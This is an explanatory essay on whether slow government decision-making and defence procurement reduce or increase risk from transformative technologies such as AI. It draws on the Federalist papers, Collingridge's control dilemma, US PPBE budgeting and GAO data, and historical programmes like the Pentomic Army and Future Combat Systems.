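# Does slow government decision-making reduce or increase the risk from transformative technologies?

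## What is slow government, and when does its pace matter?

Governments often take years to pass a law, agree a budget or buy a weapon, while some of the technologies they decide about change in months. People who study technology policy disagree about whether this slowness protects society or endangers it. Some argue that it limits the unforeseen consequences of fundamental change. They often point to defence, where they say long budgeting and purchasing cycles have kept armed forces from committing heavily to machines that later proved disappointing. Others argue that delay is itself a hazard, because dangers grow and control gets harder while officials deliberate, and companies and rival states keep moving ahead. Both sides can cite real cases. Much of the disagreement arises because "slow" can mean several things and governments deal with technology in several roles.

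### What counts as slow

A transformative technology is one that could change the economy, warfare or society as a whole, as electricity did or as artificial intelligence (AI) may. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), use the term similarly, for technologies that could speed up productivity growth across many sectors and bring new risks from misuse. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) places the agricultural and industrial revolutions a level above electricity and the internal combustion engine, which changed much of daily life but did not transform civilisation as much. The pace of government decisions already matters at the lower level, because a mistake about a technology on the scale of electricity affects nearly everyone.

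Decision lag is the time between the first usable sign that a decision is needed and when that decision takes effect. Economists often use the phrase more narrowly. Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal & Monetary Policy* separates a recognition lag, the months before statistics clearly show a recession, from a decision lag that starts only once policymakers know about the problem. The broad sense includes both, because failing to notice a danger delays a government's response just as arguing about it does.

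It is harder to say when a lag ends. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), Shaoshan Liu proposes a fairly strict test for robots that run on AI. A response counts if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded programme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Even this test is a little generous, since a formal review may run for years and change nothing, and under the broad definition the lag would continue until the review led to a change. Liu also warns that a government can respond quickly to everything it sees and still lag badly if it sees only a small share of what firms have deployed.

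"Slow" can mean that a government takes a long time to decide, that it deliberates carefully, or that it adopts a technology late. People confuse these because they often occur together, but each can occur alone. A bill can sit for three years in a committee that never holds a hearing, and so receive no deliberation at all. An agency that spent those three years preparing may make a careful decision within a week. An army can test a new vehicle, promptly reject it, and buy a later model ten years after its neighbours, adopting late even though it made each decision quickly.

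The distinction between deliberating and merely waiting matters when someone credits slowness with a good result. *The 30-Day problem*, by Lorna Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, contrasts the European Union's lengthy work on its AI Act with a January 2026 Pentagon directive that requires the department to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. According to Enow, the European process dealt with bias, transparency and accountability in ways that China's rapid deployment did not. If that is right, the benefit came from the deliberation, and waiting just as long for a vacant committee chair to be filled would not have produced it.

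### Why constitutions slow decisions down

Some of the delay is intentional. Its best-known defence is in *The Federalist*, the essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the proposed United States constitution. In *The Federalist 62* (1788), Madison defended a second legislative chamber, the Senate, partly on the ground that large single assemblies tend "to yield to the impulse of sudden and violent passions". He also argued that legislators who serve briefly and come from private life make blunders, and then fill the statute book with repeals and amendments. Merchants and farmers, he wrote, hold back from new ventures because they cannot tell what the law will be next year.

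Madison conceded that the double hurdle "may in some instances be injurious as well as beneficial". He accepted this because he thought "the facility and excess of law-making" was the disease to which American governments were most prone. The case for the Senate therefore rests partly on a judgement about whether governments more often err by acting wrongly or by failing to act. Madison was judging the American governments of the 1780s, and his conclusion does not necessarily apply to a new technology that no law covers.

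*The Federalist 63* (1788), also generally credited to Madison, gives the most quoted version of the argument. It holds that the "cool and deliberate sense of the community" ought to prevail in the end, but that the public sometimes demands something it will soon regret, and a steady body of citizens can then delay action until reason returns. Its example is Athens, which condemned citizens to drink hemlock one day and voted them statues the next. A pause is worth far more before an irreversible act like an execution than before one that the assembly could repeal the following week.

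In *The Federalist 70* (1788), Hamilton wanted quicker decisions from the president than from the legislature. He agreed that in a legislature quick decision is "oftener an evil than a benefit", because disagreement there promotes deliberation and checks the majority. Once the legislature has voted, the opposition must stop. In a divided executive, disagreement continues through every stage of carrying out the measure, and it does most damage in war and emergencies. Hamilton also argued that a divided executive hides fault, since each member can claim that the others overruled him. Similarly, when ten offices must sign a document, it is hard to find the one that delayed it.

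Both men were campaigning for ratification and took their evidence from Greece, Rome and the American states, so the essays explain the design better than they prove its merits. The design combined a slow, deliberate legislature with an energetic executive. Decisions about technology now often involve both branches, because executive officials buy weapons and license drugs under budgets and procedures that legislatures impose.

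A veto point is a stage in a decision at which somebody can stop it. In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The US constitution creates three for ordinary legislation: the president, the House and the Senate. In a European coalition government, each party may be one. Fewer changes are acceptable to every veto player when there are more of them, when their aims are further apart, and when each is more united internally.

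Tsebelis declines to say whether this is good, since people who dislike the status quo want a system that can change it and people who like it do not. On this theory, many veto players will keep deficits high in a country accustomed to high deficits, such as Italy, and low in one accustomed to low deficits, such as Switzerland. But veto points preserve only the law, so if the law already permits a technology, the technology can spread while the law stays the same.

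### Four roles and their defaults

Government delays therefore need to be sorted by the role the government is playing. Governments deal with technology in four main roles, and each has its own default, meaning what happens to the technology until the government decides.

| Role of government | Example | Default during delay |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer and user | An air force choosing a new aircraft | The technology stays out of government use |
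| Gatekeeper that must give permission | An agency that licenses drugs before sale | The technology stays off the market |
| Rule-maker for others | A legislature setting exhaust limits for cars already on sale | The technology spreads |
| Responder to emergencies | A health ministry facing an epidemic | The harm spreads |

When a government buys or approves a technology, delay holds the technology back, but when it makes rules or responds to harm, delay lets the technology or the harm spread. The same five-year delay can therefore act as a precaution in one ministry and prolong exposure to harm in another, so evidence from weapons purchases does not settle whether slow regulation of vehicle exhaust raises or lowers risk.

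These defaults don't determine whether delay is safe or dangerous. A drug kept off the market may be one that patients needed, and many technologies spread without a rule and do little harm. A buyer's delay also restrains only the buyer, so an air force that waits cannot control what a rival air force does in the meantime.

An old rule can make a government a gatekeeper by accident. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on the global governance of AI, mentions that maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel and that many states make it a crime to leave a car unattended. Nobody wrote those rules with crewless ships or driverless cars in mind, but where the rules apply, slow law reform delays the use of these machines. A legislature can also become a gatekeeper deliberately, by requiring permission before sale where it previously required nothing. But making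 that change also takes time, and the technology keeps spreading until the requirement takes effect.

The harm a slow rule-maker does depends on whether it can catch up later. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes environmental regulation as often stuck in a "catch-up mode". Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. The article still counts this as a rough success, since controls broadly caught up with growing use, and advocates of control who lost early on tended to win later as the damage became clearer and the remedies cheaper. But it says catching up works only if the environment can withstand the delay without suddenly collapsing.

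That condition concerns irreversibility, the degree to which a technology cannot be withdrawn once it is in use, even if it proves harmful. Engineers can fit cars with a new exhaust system at some expense, but rebuilding the suburbs that grew up around the car is much harder, and no government can recall knowledge once it has been published everywhere.

### The control dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the control dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) to explain why regulators so often have to catch up. At first a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. In Collingridge's words, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). By the time the effects are visible, change has become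 slow and expensive.

Marvin Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) recounts the book's example of the motor car. In 1908 designers could have altered the car easily, but no one could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Those problems are now well known, but the design is very hard to change. This is mostly because other technologies have come to depend on the car, so changing it means changing them too, and because firms and users have acquired an interest in keeping it.

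A rule-maker that waits therefore learns more about a technology but has less control over it. A gatekeeper keeps its control while it waits, because the technology cannot become entrenched before it is approved. But the gatekeeper also learns nothing from widespread use and must rely on trials, theory or other countries' experience, so Collingridge's dilemma fits cars better than it fits unlicensed drugs.

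Collingridge thought better forecasting, the usual answer to the dilemma, was hopeless. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that decision-makers cannot prove a choice right in advance and should prepare to find out that it was wrong. His remedy was to keep decisions easy to reverse, so that mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to correct. Audley Genus and Andy Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), describe how to do this. Many small units are better than a few huge ones, because each mistake is smaller and more options stay open. Low fixed costs are preferable where nobody knows what a correction would cost. The warning signs that a decision will be hard to reverse are long lead times, large unit size, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Collingridge found them in projects including tower blocks, irrigation schemes,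 nuclear power and the space shuttle.

Collingridge's advice gives some support to both sides of the argument about slow government. His preference for small steps favours expanding a technology gradually. But he also counts long lead times as a fault, and a government that needs six years to reverse a purchase makes that purchase harder to correct, whatever the machine's design. His advice is closer to expanding slowly and deciding quickly than to slowness in general.

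Croy objects that reversibility costs money, and that deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says nobody can have. In 1908, no one could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution. A less flexible course may also be better when a problem is urgent, as with the search for an AIDS cure. The objection is sound, but it weakens Collingridge's claim of total ignorance more than his advice to favor reversible options. Croy himself thinks knowledge comes by degrees (the effects of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to foresee than those of a car in 1908) and would keep some reversible options among those under development.

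The later record supports this milder version. Most of the environmental successes that *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews involved hazards that scientists already understood, even where the technology was new. A new kind of factory, for example, still emits familiar pollutants. The dilemma is much worse when a technology does harm in a new way, when the harm depends on how people react to the technology, or when the technology is a broad capability with no clear boundaries.

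### The pacing problem

A second difficulty concerns speed alone. The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. The term owes much of its popularity to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. In his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argues that the gap is widening because technologies such as computing and DNA sequencing have improved exponentially, while legislatures have become gridlocked and agencies and courts have slowed. As a result, some activities fall under obsolete rules and others have no meaningful oversight.

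The obsolete rules show that moving fast once is not enough. In one of Marchant and colleagues' examples, the US Congress tied legal requirements on air quality to a particular ozone standard without allowing for changes to it, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise the standard periodically. Enforcing the requirements unaltered after a revision would have been absurd, and passing the law faster would not have prevented the problem.

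In his introduction to the book, Andrew Askland considers a more relaxed policy, in which the law ignores most research until a product nears the market. The objection is that lawmakers who start late have more to learn in less time, and by then other systems may have locked the technology in. This repeats Collingridge's point, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) accordingly treats the pacing problem as compounding the control dilemma.

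Keeping pace with a technology and predicting its effects are different problems, and acting faster solves only the first. A legislature that could act overnight would know no more than a slow one about what a new technology will do in twenty years. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes lawmakers as caught between "reckless action", taken without enough facts, and "paralysis". Which is worse depends a good deal on the government's role, because an applicant has to wait for a paralysed gatekeeper, but a product stays on sale while a rule-maker is paralysed.

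## How do defence budgeting and procurement slow the adoption of new technology?

When a government buys a technology, it has to wait until officials finish deciding, and the United States armed forces are notorious for how long that takes. How much the delay protects against bad purchases depends on how officials use the time. They spend some of it testing equipment and checking prices, some getting the consent of Congress, and much of the rest waiting for a date in the budget calendar.

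### From a need to a budget

A purchase begins with a requirement, which states what the forces lack and what a new system must be able to do. Until 2025 most large programmes took their requirements through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), where a council of senior officers from across the services checked that the need was real and could send the proposal back. The Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has since abolished JCIDS, so each service now largely decides for itself whether it needs a new system. The department's memorandum ordering the change, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, gave each service 90 days to begin reviewing its own procedures.

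A requirement does not come with funding. To get it, the request has to pass through Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE), the process by which the department decides what to fund. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, introduced the first version in 1961 so that officials would compare several options and count their costs over several years. The Commission on PPBE Reform's *Final Report* (2024), the result of a study Congress ordered, explains how the four phases work.

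In the planning phase, policy officials study threats, war games and gaps in the forces, then issue guidance on what the services should prioritise. The draft circulates among many offices, and each can press for weaker wording, though nobody formally vetoes a technology. The department missed the February deadline set by law in seven of the ten years from 2014 to 2023. The services had their own deadlines, and built their plans from drafts or the previous year's guidance.

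Programming turns the guidance into a detailed five-year plan. Each service spends at least a year on its proposal and must stay within a fixed total, so a new system gets in only if the service spends less on something else. The service's planners can leave it out. If they include it, the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), whose analysts advise the secretary, can recommend a cut, and the deputy secretary makes the final decision.

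In the budgeting phase, the comptroller's staff check the price and ask whether the service can spend the money on time. The White House budget office can still change the figures. The president's budget is due in Congress on the first Monday in February, and committees in both houses can then cut or refuse any line in it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who first directed the Pentagon's joint AI centre, once went to a House subcommittee hoping for room to experiment, but its members demanded an account of every line. He left feeling "punched in the face for 30 minutes", according to Jake Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

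Execution means spending the money within limits that Congress sets. Congress grants each sum for one purpose, such as research, procurement or day-to-day operations, and for a period of one to five years. These divisions suit a tank, which engineers design before a factory builds it, but they suit software badly because one team may design, release and repair the same program in a single week. Managers can shift small sums between programmes on their own, but a larger transfer needs the approval of all the congressional defence committees and can take many months.

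Congress also tends to miss its deadline for passing a budget, the start of the fiscal year on 1 October. It then usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps existing programmes running and generally forbids new ones. New programmes have to wait, typically for about a quarter of the year and sometimes longer, even if nobody in Congress objects to them.

### A need reported in February 2026

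Suppose an army unit finds in February 2026 that its drones cannot cope with a new kind of jamming, and asks for better ones. The president's budget for fiscal 2027 is due in Congress that month, so the request is too late to be included. The next chance is the plan for fiscal 2028, which the army's planners probably began the previous autumn.

| Date | What happens to the request |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | The unit reports the need. Guidance for the fiscal 2028 plan is due the same month. |
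| Summer 2026 | The army submits its five-year plan, with the drones in it if they have survived the competition for money. |
| Autumn 2026 | CAPE and the comptroller review the plan. |
| February 2027 | The president sends Congress the fiscal 2028 budget. |
| 1 October 2027 | Fiscal 2028 begins, and the army can start spending if Congress has passed the budget. |
| January 2028 or later | The army can start spending if a stopgap covered the first three months. |

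The money therefore arrives at least 20 months after the request, and nobody has signed a contract by then. The Commission on PPBE Reform found that an issue often takes two years to get through all the phases, and sometimes four or more.

The services can get round the budget calendar by declaring a need urgent or asking for a transfer of money within the year. Officials also told the commission that they can change the budget late in the process if senior leaders think the matter is important enough and everyone agrees. The full delay therefore falls mainly on technologies without a powerful sponsor, which many new technologies lack at first.

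### From a budget to a working system

Once a programme has money, a contracting officer compares bids and checks that the terms follow the law. A losing bidder can delay the award by lodging a protest. Divided responsibility within the department causes further delay, as it did in the Replicator Initiative. The Pentagon launched Replicator in 2023 to deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. The initiative had no budget line of its own, which its sponsors thought would avoid new bureaucracy. Two officials who worked on it told Steckler that borrowing money from the military services meant using their existing contracts, and that a committee of the services chose the aircraft. For the main system, one office managed the aircraft and another managed the munition. Steckler also blames weak American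 manufacturing, so better procurement alone would not have met the target.

Software also needs an authorisation to operate before it can run on a military network. An official grants this by formally accepting that the system is secure enough. The checks can be thorough. The department's cybersecurity testing guidebook sets out six stages, which begin with listing the security requirements and working out where an attacker might get in, and end with a mock attack on a unit using the system.

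Finally, US law requires field tests of weapons "under realistic combat conditions" by the kind of people who will use them. Testers report on whether the weapon works and is fit for use, and the official in charge of the programme decides whether to continue. Steckler cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that testing accounts for 21 per cent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 per cent for guided weapons. Testing can also go on for years after a programme starts quickly. The navy signed a contract for an unmanned helicopter, the MQ-8C Fire Scout, in 2012, a year after an urgent request from the field. The aircraft first flew in 2013, but the navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, and decided to give it up in 2024.

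The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, tracks how long the largest weapon programmes take from their formal start to a first usable capability. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the 43 programmes that had already reached that point took 132 months on average. Another 17 with a date for reaching it expected to take an average of 149 months, or just over 12 years, up from the previous year's figure. The true average for unfinished programmes may well be higher, since six have yet to set a new date and others have kept their final date while postponing the tests that come before it.

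The wait for a first appropriation falls mostly before the period GAO measures, and it is short compared with the decade that follows. Even if Congress funded every request immediately, a complex aircraft could still take ten years. GAO mostly blames the way the department develops weapons. The department fixes requirements years ahead, works through design, testing and production in sequence, and often starts with technology that is not ready.

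The department's fast route, the "middle tier" pathway, lets programmes skip many of the usual steps and is meant to take five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that GAO reviewed entered it with immature technologies, and most of those now on the pathway need more development before troops can use what they produce. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter entered with proven technology and reached full production within five years. GAO wants the department to admit only mature technologies to the pathway, or to develop the immature ones separately, and the department agrees.

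GAO noted in June 2026 that each month of delay leaves troops relying on ageing and less capable equipment for longer (quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Can the Pentagon Buy Faster*).

### What the delays produce

Shortening this process without making it reckless requires knowing what each delay produces. Some delays produce useful information, such as a field test that reveals a drone fails when an enemy jams it, or an independent cost estimate. Since 2009, CAPE has been responsible for estimating the cost of major programmes separately from the service that wants them, and the department typically budgets for CAPE's figure. The timing of such work matters, because a test result is much less useful once mass production has begun.

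Other delays give elected representatives the chance to approve or refuse spending. Congress may learn little from budget hearings about whether a weapon works, but its members decide whether the public should pay for it. The Commission on PPBE Reform counted this among the strengths of the present system. It thought that hearing from many parties slows decisions but produces budgets that officials can defend, and it praised the Department of Defense for publishing far more detail than many allied countries do.

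Other delays do neither. The jam-resistant drones in the example have to wait from February 2026 until the army submits its plan in the summer, and nobody learns anything about drones in the meantime. A stopgap budget arises from the process of getting consent, but its ban on new programmes isn't based on a judgement about any of them. Duplicate paperwork also causes this kind of delay. Congressional staff told the commission that some of the documents justifying the budget repeat the previous year's text with minor edits, and that they send the department the same questions every year. Many of the offices that spend operating money have never seen the documents that justify it.

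The defence budget process takes about two years, but delays in its earlier phases leave too little time to check prices. The comptroller's staff often have two to four weeks for the budgeting phase, when six to eight would be best.

Some of the steps that delay adoption are also useful. JCIDS mostly made programmes wait, but it also obliged the services to agree on what they needed. Steckler calls it slow but clarifying, and warns that without some minimum standards companies may not know what to build. Security reviews also produce information, but when a second office repeats a review for a similar network, it learns very little more. Reciprocity, in which one office accepts another's authorisation, would remove the repetition and keep the check, as long as the two networks really are similar.

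The commission's recommendations fit this division fairly well, though it did not use these terms. After two years of work and more than 400 interviews, its most consistent finding was that the process is not agile enough to respond to new threats and technologies. Its main recommendation, of 28, was to replace PPBE with a new Defense Resourcing System, in which each service would make one submission instead of two. It also proposed letting some new programmes start under a stopgap budget, allowing the department to carry 5 per cent of its operating money into a second year, and raising the limits on transfers that managers can make themselves. Most of these changes would shorten queues. The commission also wanted to strengthen CAPE's analysis and preserve congressional oversight.

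Robert Hale, who chaired the reform commission, said that the department could act on many of the recommendations at once but might need up to five years to carry out all of them, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, thought the most important change had to come from Congress. In a statement that Joint Base San Antonio published, she called on lawmakers to return to "predictable and routine resourcing".

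### The push for speed

The current administration has moved faster and been less selective about which delays it tries to remove. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its operational test office by nearly 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent, according to Steckler. Two former directors of testing argued that this could leave the armed forces with new tools that fail when they are most needed. The cuts may also save little time, because the law still requires testing and, as Steckler points out, the pace of human evaluators is one limit on how quickly anyone can validate an autonomous system.

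In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a wider reform of acquisition. His memorandum, as quoted in Hastings (2026), *Discussion on Hegseth memo*, said that "Speed to capability delivery is now our organizing principle". Under the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, buyers are to prefer products that arrive sooner "even when they do not meet every requirement", and officials are to settle bid protests faster and make the losers pay. The department has also put whole families of weapons under single executives, which addresses the split responsibility that hampered Replicator. The plan explicitly allows more risk, as Mondaq's *War Secretary Announces Strategy Regarding Defense Acquisition Reform* notes, and it gave the services 60 days to produce their own plans.

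An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argues for accepting that risk. When the United States had an uncontested lead in technology, the article says, its main dangers were overspending and buying equipment faster than the forces could absorb it, but now the greater danger is falling behind. It adds that the reforms will fail if they undermine the tests that show whether new equipment works.

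Hegseth applied the same reasoning to AI in a strategy memorandum dated 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". The memorandum does not define alignment, which in AI research means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend, but in government offices often means getting everyone to agree. Either meaning fits the sentence, but the first would mean accepting a much larger risk.

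The practical orders are clearer. The department must be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, the rule that Enow contrasted with Europe's slow work on its AI Act. An office that refuses a data request from the department's chief AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate includes security authorisations, testing and certification alongside contracting and hiring. The list therefore does not distinguish checks that produce information from paperwork that only adds delay. The board cannot waive Congress's requirement for realistic field tests, which is in a statute, but it can waive many of the department's own testing rules.

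Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the memorandum measures success by the rate of adoption and ignores reliability. This is largely fair, since the monthly reports are to focus on deployment speed, but slightly overstated. The Department of War also ordered measures of "mission impact" and tied future funding to them, so a tool that did not help its users could lose its funding, though perhaps only after doing some harm.

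### What has happened since

Commercial AI tools have reached staff much faster than weapons usually do. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers leading commercial models to its three million personnel, in December 2025. That was a month before the memorandum and about three years after ChatGPT made such models popular. However, the launch date is little evidence of how many people rely on the platform for serious work.

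The AI projects moved quickly partly because Hegseth's memorandum drew on a large spending law that Congress passed in 2025 and on a reserve fund, so they did not have to wait for the fiscal 2028 budget. It also helped that software needs no factory and that companies had already built the models for other customers.

The US military has also used the same models in operations. Maven, a system the Pentagon has been developing since 2017, helps staff find and process targets. An official told the press that older image-recognition software had raised Maven's output from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's model Claude raised it to 5,000. Steckler, who reports these figures, doubts that the increase is transformative, because the faster bombing of Iran in 2026 did not bring strategic success.

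The White House has since extended the policy. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that replaced a more cautious one from the Biden administration, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). According to Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, the memorandum directs the department to bring in advanced models from several suppliers more quickly and to update its directive on autonomous weapons. It is too early to judge the reforms' effect on major weapons. The programme data in GAO's July 2026 assessment come mostly from 2025, and a system that takes 12 years to deliver would show little change within a few months.

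In a study published in August 2026, Steckler, a former army aviation officer, used the example of autonomous drones to identify eight barriers that still slow military AI. Several of them have little to do with how fast officials decide. Small drones cannot carry enough computing power for the best models. American factories depend on Chinese batteries and other parts. One of the army's own managers said in 2024 that its data was "spread out all over the place" and unlabelled. Habits also change slowly. The army began work on a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in 2025.

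He would remove some of these barriers and keep others. He wants the department to hire more technical specialists, back small firms and drop failing projects early. He recommends modernising the procedures for testing and human oversight, and matching the amount of testing to the system. Ukraine used to take one to two years to approve unmanned systems and now takes as little as two weeks, but its drones are cheap enough for soldiers to throw away the ones that don't work, which is not true of a robotic fighter aircraft.

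Steckler argues for testing partly because it can speed up adoption. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces off Yemen, the captain of a warship put off installing an AI software update because of doubts about relying on the system in combat. The update had already been through budgeting, contracting and approval. If the Pentagon tests less, more commanders may put off installing updates for the same reason.

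## Has slow adoption protected armed forces from bad bets on technology?

In December 2025, the defence website War on the Rocks published *The Case for Caution*, in which Morgan Plummer (2025) argued that the defence department's slowness "may be the only thing saving the Pentagon from its own enthusiasm". A month later, Hegseth ordered almost the opposite, telling the Pentagon to deploy new AI models within 30 days of release. Plummer is a former army officer and defence official who now works for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. His essay clearly states the case for slow adoption, and the history it relies on can be checked against other records.

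### Plummer's argument

Plummer starts from the premise that the Pentagon overcommits to technologies that look revolutionary. In his account, pundits warn that America will fall behind, congressional staff ask why the department isn't moving faster, and leaders then redesign the forces around a machine that doesn't yet work. Such redesigns are hard to undo, he adds, because they change units, doctrine and supply systems all at once. He also believes that bureaucratic inertia keeps the department from doing this more often. He admits that its "slow and steady" approach to AI probably owes more to inertia than to judgement, but he thinks the approach still helps.

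He then applies this to AI, which he considers too unreliable to organise an army around. Language models state falsehoods with confidence, and in one test marines hidden in a cardboard box walked up to an autonomous weapon undetected. He argues that the Pentagon can learn little from AI's success in business, because companies have clean data and nobody is trying to fool their sensors. AI has improved a good deal since he wrote, which weakens some of these examples, but the historical argument doesn't depend on them.

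Plummer's recommendations are less conservative than the essay's title suggests. He wants the forces to use AI now for intelligence analysis, logistics, training and administration, and to run more experiments in the field. He wants Congress to pay for replacing the department's oldest computer systems, and to require independent testers to try to break any AI system before it helps select or strike targets. But he would slow down any plan to reorganise the services around AI before the people who use it trust it. Most of these recommendations call for careful preparation, which inertia does not supply, so evidence that inertia itself has done some good has to come from the history.

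### The Pentomic Army

Plummer's main example is the US Army's reorganisation for nuclear war in the 1950s. Commanders had long massed troops to win battles, but massed troops would be an easy target for an atomic weapon, as Army Times' *Should the Army bring back the Pentomic Division* (2025) explains. The army therefore split each division into five "battle groups", each large enough to fight alone but small enough that the army could accept losing it. Each battle group had five companies of five platoons. The name "Pentomic" combined the number five with "atomic".

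*The Pentomic Era*, Andrew Bacevich's history of the army in those years, shows that most of this happened quickly. The 101st Airborne Division converted first, in the autumn of 1956, and shrank from about 17,000 soldiers to 11,486. The army then announced that its 18 other active divisions would follow within two years, according to Time's *The Pentomic Division*. An army can reorganise its units by issuing orders, without waiting for factories to build new equipment.

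The equipment came much more slowly. In fiscal 1957 missiles and nuclear weapons took more than 43 per cent of the army's research and development effort, compared with 4.5 per cent for new vehicles. Infantry needed armoured carriers to survive on a nuclear battlefield, but the new model had not reached all units by the end of the decade. Slow procurement therefore did not stop the reorganisation, and it made the results worse.

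The army did run tests, but it staged the best known one largely for show. In the Nevada desert in 1955, an armoured force waited about 3,000 metres from a 30-kiloton atomic explosion and began its advance eight minutes later. The exercise impressed reporters, but the army had postponed it three times to get the right weather, and for half an hour beforehand the crews sat sealed in their vehicles, unable to see, move or shoot. Radiation forced the leading tanks to turn aside when they came within 890 metres of the blast site. A classified army report called the exercise "an unrealistic maneuver".

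The army learned more from ordinary field exercises. A division commander now had to direct as many as 16 separate units, and the divisions couldn't keep themselves supplied during continuous operations. Years later General Paul Freeman said of the concept, "Thank God we never had to go to war with it," but most officers had kept their criticism quiet while its designers were still serving.

After John F. Kennedy took office in January 1961, the army dropped the scheme with what Bacevich calls "almost unseemly haste". The experiment had lasted less than five years from the first conversion. Plummer says that it took nearly a decade, and blames PPBE, the Pentagon's budget process. PPBE cannot be to blame, because its first version dates from 1961, when the army was already abandoning its Pentomic divisions. At most it could have delayed their replacement. Plummer's argument also requires the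 budget process to have restrained a bad decision, but if it had stretched out the episode, it would have prolonged one.

The army also got rid of the divisions more easily than the weapons. It kept tactical nuclear missiles long after the doctrine that justified them had gone. By the late 1950s the Soviet Union had a similar arsenal, and Bacevich thinks American enthusiasm may well have encouraged it. Plummer is right that some of the damage was hard to undo, but the lasting damage lay more in the weapons and the Soviet response than in the army's structure.

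Australia adopted the idea later and fared no better. It introduced a similar "pentropic" division in 1960 and abandoned it in 1965, after much disruption and, in the view of the Australian Army Research Centre, no visible benefit. Australia had four years of American experience to learn from, but it learned little because the Americans had kept their complaints private.

### Future Combat Systems

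In the early 2000s the army made a similar bet on information. Future Combat Systems (FCS), the largest acquisition programme it had ever planned, was meant to equip entire brigades with new vehicles, drones, robots and sensors, all joined by a wireless network. In theory, soldiers who saw the enemy first could shoot first, so their vehicles would need less armour. The army wanted vehicles under 20 tons, light enough to fly in a C-130 transport plane.

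The army later asked RAND to find out what had gone wrong. RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012) puts much of the blame on haste at the start. In 2001 the army halved the time allowed for working out concepts and requirements before the formal review that would launch full development. When that review took place, nobody had done the technical analysis behind most of the requirements. Planners first used war games to look for problems, but came to treat them as proof that the concept worked. Experts warned that the weight limit was too close to the most a C-130 could carry. The two capabilities on which everything else depended, C-130 transport and instant battlefield intelligence, had the weakest technical basis.

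The army restructured the programme in 2004 and again in 2007. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* records that Robert Gates, the defence secretary, cancelled the vehicles in April 2009, when their estimated cost had passed $87 billion. Gates said that the designs did not reflect what soldiers had learned from close fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that he needed more confidence in the technology. According to Robinson's *DOD memo sets tone for Army's future after FCS* (2009), a memorandum of 23 June formally ended the entire programme, and smaller projects took over some of its parts. *Future Combat System*, by the Lexington Institute, a defence think tank, puts the spending at $20 billion over nearly a decade. The first brigade was not due until fiscal 2015.

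This is probably the best evidence for Plummer's view, though he doesn't use it in quite this way. The vehicles were still years from production when the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan exposed the weakness of light armour, so the army had not yet bought them in quantity. A faster programme might have delivered thinly protected vehicles just as roadside bombs were killing soldiers.

However, inertia had helped to keep the programme going, and it took a defence secretary to end it. RAND found that strong support from senior leaders got FCS started quickly but then made it harder to adjust when the technology disappointed. The years of delay were useful mainly because a war happened to take place during them. A few more months of engineering analysis in 2002 might have revealed the weight problem for a tiny fraction of $20 billion.

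### The F-35

The F-35 fighter works well enough for the United States and its allies to have taken more than 1,100 of them, but it ran into trouble because it was built before testing had shown what needed fixing. Production began in 2006, and the original development programme ended only in March 2024, more than ten years late, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). Pentagon officials call this overlap concurrency. It saves time if the tests go well, but if they find faults, the manufacturer has to change the design and also repair the aircraft it has already built.

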